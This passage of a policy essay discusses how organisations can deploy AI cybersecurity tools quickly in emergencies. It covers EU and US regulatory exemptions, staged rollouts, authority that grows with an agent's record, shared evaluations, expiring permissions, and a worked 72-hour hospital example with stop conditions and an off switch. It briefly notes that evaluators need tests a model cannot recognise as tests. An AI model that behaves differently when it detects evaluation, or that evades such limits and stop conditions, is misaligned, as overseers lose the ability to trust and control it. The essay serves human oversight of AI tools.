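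McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) describes two further limits. The rule covers only operators that a national government has designated as critical, and it largely exempts systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Because of the exemption, a vendor could avoid an assessment by launching an unfinished tool in November 2027, which would be a reason to hurry unrelated to attackers.

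The cybersecurity exemption lets a company deploy a defence the day it needs one, but it leaves all the testing to the vendor and the buyer. It also rests on a narrow idea of harm as physical damage, but the CrowdStrike fault grounded aircraft and disrupted hospitals without causing any. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission, in a May 2026 review, thought it too early to change the high-risk list but is watching proposals to add systems that keep infrastructure reliable and running. Adding them could make some defensive tools high-risk.

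US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes such memos as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, which Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A tool that can disconnect a veterans' hospital would probably qualify, but a spam filter would not. The memo does not cover national security systems.

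Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, with tests that simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. They had 365 days to document compliance, a deadline that passed in April 2026. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground lets an agency argue that waiting is more dangerous than deploying. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

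| Exception | Who decides | What it postpones or removes | How long it lasts | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, ordinary route | National market surveillance authority | The formal assessment | A "limited period", with no fixed maximum | The Commission and other EU countries |
| Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection authority | Permission to start | Until the authority decides | The same, except for sensitive police data |
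| M-25-21 | The agency's own chief AI officer | Any minimum practice, including testing | No fixed end, but subject to reassessment | The budget office and the public |

The European rule makes the decision more independent, at least on the ordinary route, because the authority that decides does not need the tool itself. The American officer works for the agency that wants the tool, and a White House fact sheet described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". But the American rule is stronger on public disclosure. Article 46 does not require anyone to publish an authorisation, so a researcher could not count how often regulators used it or check whether the later assessments took place. One rule could include an independent decision, a fixed end date and a public list, and none of these would delay a defender by more than the hours it takes to write down the reasons.

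### Release in stages

The CrowdStrike outage led Microsoft to set rules for other companies' security software. Since April 2025, members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for makers of Windows security products, have had to release updates to successive groups of machines and watch for problems. They also have to test their incident response plans.

Microsoft also began work on letting security products run outside the Windows kernel, where an error is less likely to crash the whole machine. It built a recovery feature that can deliver a fix to computers that fail to start, which addresses the main weakness of rollback.

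In October 2024, CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber agency published *Safe Software Deployment*, voluntary guidance for all software makers. They advise companies to plan and test a release, then use the new version internally, give it to a small outside group, and widen the release in controlled steps. They also advise companies to use what they learn to plan the next release.

The best evidence for staging is still the outage, because a two-hour hold would probably have confined the crashes to the first group. Neither Microsoft nor its partners appear to have published how many bad updates the early groups have caught since 2025. That count would be easy to collect and would show whether the rule works.

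A first group also has to be large and varied enough to include machines that will fail. If a fault affects one machine in 20, a random sample of 60 machines has a 95% chance of including at least one affected machine. If it affects one in 100, the chance drops to 45%, and the vendor would need about 300 machines to get back to 95%. Sixty identical laptops from the IT department would be much less informative than a random sample.

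Staging leaves the machines that are updated last exposed for longer, as its critics object, but the harm is large mainly when stages last days. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an attack breaks into 240 unprotected machines a day and that an update would stop it. Holding the update back from nearly everyone for a week would lead to almost 1,700 more break-ins, which is hard to defend, while a four-hour hold would lead to about 40.

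Staged rollouts need more care when the update is a security patch, because any attacker in the first group receives the patch too. Attackers can now turn a patch into a working exploit within hours, so the last stage should begin before they are likely to have one. A vendor can also update internet-facing machines right after the first group.

Staged rollouts can also miss a change to the AI model. Many AI tools send data to a model on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can replace the model without installing anything on the customer's machines. Unless the vendor switches customers over group by group, every customer gets the new model's mistakes at once. A buyer can ask for a contract that requires gradual switching and includes the right to stay on the old model for a few days.

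### Authority that grows with the record

A company can start using an AI tool it doesn't yet trust if the tool has little power at first. The tool begins by only giving advice. Later it may take actions that staff can easily reverse, such as disconnecting a laptop, and later still it may act alone on more important machines. This limits the damage from faults that short tests won't find.

Giving agents authority gradually has wide support among experts. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but says the evidence behind the ten varies considerably. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security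 priorities. But nobody seems to have measured how much damage gradual authority prevents.

Each step needs a pass mark, and simple arithmetic can supply one. Let H be the harm from wrongly disconnecting a healthy machine, and B the benefit of disconnecting an infected machine immediately instead of waiting for a person to approve it. Acting alone is worthwhile if the share of alarms that are real is greater than

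H / (H + B)

If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $500 in lost work, and leaving an infected one connected until somebody approves the action costs $4,500, the tool may act alone when more than 10% of its alarms are real. For a server that holds patient records, a wrong disconnection might cost $900,000, and waiting for approval during a real infection $100,000. More than 90% of alarms must then be real, so the same tool might be allowed to act alone on laptops but not on that server.

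It also takes much longer to show that a tool meets the higher pass mark. If a tool's alarms are independent of each other, two correct alarms in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that more than 10% are real, but showing that more than 90% are real takes 29. A company can therefore hand over the least dangerous powers within days, while a tool that raises one alarm a week about servers would need more than half a year of perfect results. Staged attacks can shorten the wait, though they may be easier to detect than real ones.

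During the advisory stage, the people who approve each action may simply agree with the tool, as analysts in Bono's trial often did when their tool had wrongly cleared an email. The measured error rate will then be lower than the true one, so someone who has not seen the tool's verdicts should judge a sample of cases.

Waiting for human approval takes minutes on each alarm, which may be all an attacker needs. This delay is a good reason to hand reversible actions over to the AI tool early, but a weaker reason to hand over the others. If the tool has already cut off a laptop that an attack came from, a human can take an hour to decide what to do about a records server.

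Defenders should also reduce an AI tool's authority when the evidence for that authority goes out of date. If the vendor replaces the model or the error rate rises, defenders can limit the tool to giving advice until it passes testing again.

### Testing before anyone needs the tool

In an emergency, a firm can spend less time testing a tool that somebody else has already evaluated. If a shared evaluation halves the chance of a serious fault before the firm buys the tool, p in the earlier formula falls from 10% to 5%. At a daily attack loss of $250,000, the firm's optimal testing time then falls from seven days to zero, and its expected cost falls from $4.2 million to $2.5 million. These figures overstate the benefit, because a shared evaluation mostly finds faults that would affect every buyer, and the firm would still have to test for faults specific to its own network.

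DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a public contest to test AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven finalist teams built systems for the contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in open-source software, so they knew the right answers. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They took about 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and a task cost about $152.

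The organisers accepted a patch only if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its own functional tests, so a system could not score by deleting the faulty feature. The functional tests are the check that a firm in a hurry is most likely to skip. The systems found 54 flaws but left 11 without an accepted patch, so a buyer who looked only at the number found would have overestimated how much the tools could repair.

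Systems in the contest also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The gap between Java and C patches for these flaws became public before most firms had considered buying such a tool. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so others could run them on new code.

Organising the challenge took two years, and models have improved so much since 2025 that its scores are a poor guide to today's products. But an evaluator could reuse its method, planting new flaws every few months and running each new tool on them within a day. The flaws would have to stay secret, or vendors could train their models on the answers.

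The contest also did not test tools that act on a live network. Testing those would need a test range, which is a realistic copy of a network where tools and attackers can do no real damage. AISI already uses such ranges to measure how well models attack, and an evaluator could use similar ones to count how many attacks a defensive tool stops and how many healthy machines it disconnects. GAO recommends that the Pentagon make more use of digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

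GAO also disputes the common complaint that testing causes delay. It has found that many weapons programmes began with unrealistic plans and that testing only revealed this, though programmes often blame their delays on problems found in tests.

Europe is building shared AI testing facilities slowly. The amended AI Act requires each EU country to take part in at least one regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. In a sandbox, companies can test AI under supervision before selling it. The tests may take place in real conditions, but the Act does not reserve sandboxes for security tools.

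Standing evaluators need independent funding, since a tester whom vendors pay has a reason to please them. They also need tests that a model cannot recognise as tests. Industry bodies could help by pooling results from their members' real networks, as the RECOVERY trial did with patients from many hospitals. A single firm may see too few attacks in a year to judge a tool, but 200 firms together would see enough.

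### Making sure the later tests happen

Many emergency policies rely on a promise to finish testing later. Accelerated approval, a US procedure that began in 1992, has the longest record of such promises. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or better.

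In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval. For 104 of them, the confirmatory trials were still incomplete. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, a few by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

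Some delay in confirmatory trials was unavoidable, because trials take years and patients have little reason to join one when they might not get a drug their doctor can already prescribe. But companies also profit from delay, because they can sell the drug in the meantime. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

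Trials that do finish often fail to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still undecided. Early approval was not necessarily a mistake, since some patients got a useful drug years sooner, but these results show that a promise to test later is worth much less than a finished test.

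In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a drug company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and made companies report progress every six months. Similarly, before a company gives a security tool it has bought any authority to act, it can schedule the postponed tests and name the person who will run them.

An expiry date works better still, because permission ends if nobody acts. A drug stays on the market when its trial is overdue, but a tool whose permission to disconnect machines lapses after 30 days loses that permission if its test is late. An expiry date would also have forced a review of an arrangement like the Nimrod's refuelling system, which stayed in use after the war that had justified it. Emergency use authorizations are weaker in this respect because they can last for years.

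Permission to use the tool could lapse during an attack. The company can reduce this risk by restricting the tool to giving advice instead of switching it off, and by allowing one short extension that somebody has to justify in writing. The limit is one because renewing the permission every month would, in practice, remove the expiry date.

Incident reporting addresses a different problem, which is that each buyer discovers the same fault alone. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Medicine offers good evidence that reporting works. For example, doctors' reports exposed the side effect of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Reporting takes a few hours after an incident and does not delay deployment. But attackers can learn from a public report which tool a company uses and how it fails, so an industry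 body may have to collect reports in confidence and publish them without names.

Making vendors liable for the harm they cause could lead them to test more, but contracts often prevent this. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped the company's liability at less than $10 million, a small fraction of the loss Delta reported. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could let it recover more than the cap. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that make producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim under those rules, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so an airline could not recover its lost sales.

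If vendors were fully liable when their tools crashed a computer, but not when a customer suffered a break-in while waiting for an update, they would wait too long to release updates. A court or legislature could reduce this bias by limiting damages for vendors that released in stages, kept records and withdrew a bad update quickly.

### A 72-hour example

An organization can carry out these policies in three days. Suppose that on a Monday morning a hospital group learns that attackers using AI are breaking into other hospitals. The group has 5,000 desktops and laptops and 1,000 servers and medical devices. A vendor offers it an AI tool that isolates infected machines. The numbers in this example are invented.

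Under one such policy, the security chief declares the emergency, but the head of IT operations decides how much the AI tool may do, because the chief would be blamed for a break-in and so has a reason to rush. Before testing the tool, the two write down how much harm each day of delay might cause, which tests they are postponing, and what results the tool must reach. If they set the pass marks after seeing the results, they would be tempted to set them just low enough for the tool to pass.

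| Time | What the tool may do | What it must achieve to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–24 | Read stored logs and act on spare test machines | Catch 24 of 30 staged attacks, with at most three false alarms a day |
| Hours 24–48 | Isolate 60 ordinary computers and advise on everything else | All 60 reconnect within ten minutes, with at most three false alarms |
| Hours 48–72 | Isolate 500 ordinary computers, then all 5,000, and ask before touching anything else | No stop condition met |
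| Day 30 | Advise only, unless someone has signed off the postponed tests | Pass those tests |

On the first day, staff replay 30 days of logs. The tool would have isolated 66 machines, but only six were infected. The other 60 were false alarms, or two a day. The nightly backup caused 24 of them. Staff exempt the backup program only on the server where it runs, because attackers could use a wider exemption to avoid detection. This leaves 1.2 false alarms a day.

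Other staff launch 30 harmless imitation attacks on the test machines, and the tool catches 27. With so few attacks, the tool's true detection rate could be as low as 73%, which would still be useful. Someone also tries to trick the tool into isolating healthy machines, and the team practises switching it off while the network is down.

Six of the 42 remaining alarms were real, or 14%. That is above the 10% pass mark for laptops in the earlier example and far below the 90% for a records server. The laptop result is uncertain, because with a sample of only 42 the true share could still be 5%. But the logs come from a month with few attacks. If attacks triple and the number of false alarms stays the same, a third of the alarms will be real.

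On the second day, staff let the tool isolate 60 computers of different ages and models, from different departments. At 1.2 false alarms a day across 6,000 machines, it would probably not isolate any of the 60 by mistake, so staff would learn almost nothing by just watching them. Instead, they order it to isolate each one for five minutes at an agreed time, to see whether the machine reconnects and what stops working. Meanwhile, the tool only advises on the other 5,940 machines, and staff count its false alarms there. If the true rate were ten a day, they would have only a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer false alarms that day.

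On the third day the tool may isolate 500 ordinary computers by itself, and after six hours all 5,000. It still has to ask before it touches a server or medical device. Three stop conditions return it to advising:

- It isolates a machine that it had no permission to touch.
- It raises more than five false alarms in a day, which a tool with the expected rate would do by chance about once in two years.
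- It tries to isolate more than ten machines in an hour.

The last condition could be met because the tool is malfunctioning or because a real attack is spreading quickly. Either way, a person has to check immediately, so someone with the power to lift the limit must be on call. If nobody can respond within minutes at night, the limit should be higher then.

At the earlier figure of $250,000 a day, the hospital group loses $250,000 on the first day of testing and about $50,000 on each of the next two, when the tool's advice prevents most of the damage. At the earlier testing speed, the three days reduce the expected loss from faults from $5 million to $3.7 million. If the limits on what the tool may do also halve the damage from a serious fault, the expected total, including the losses during testing, is about $2.2 million, compared with $5 million for switching the tool on untested and with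 full powers. In this example the limits save more than the tests do, and they take only an hour or two to set up. The total leaves out losses from attacks on servers that succeed while the tool waits for approval.

If the attackers are already inside the network, even one day is too long to wait. The group could instead spend an hour setting the limits, rehearsing the off switch and isolating a few test machines, then let the tool act on ordinary computers. The group would run the replay and the staged attacks while the tool is in use.

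In both versions, the account that lets the tool isolate machines expires on day 30. By then the tool should have run through one month-end closing of the books, and an outside team should have spent several days trying to fool it. Someone who did not choose the tool reads the results and decides whether to renew its access. If there are no results, the tool can still warn the hospital but cannot isolate machines until the tests are finished.
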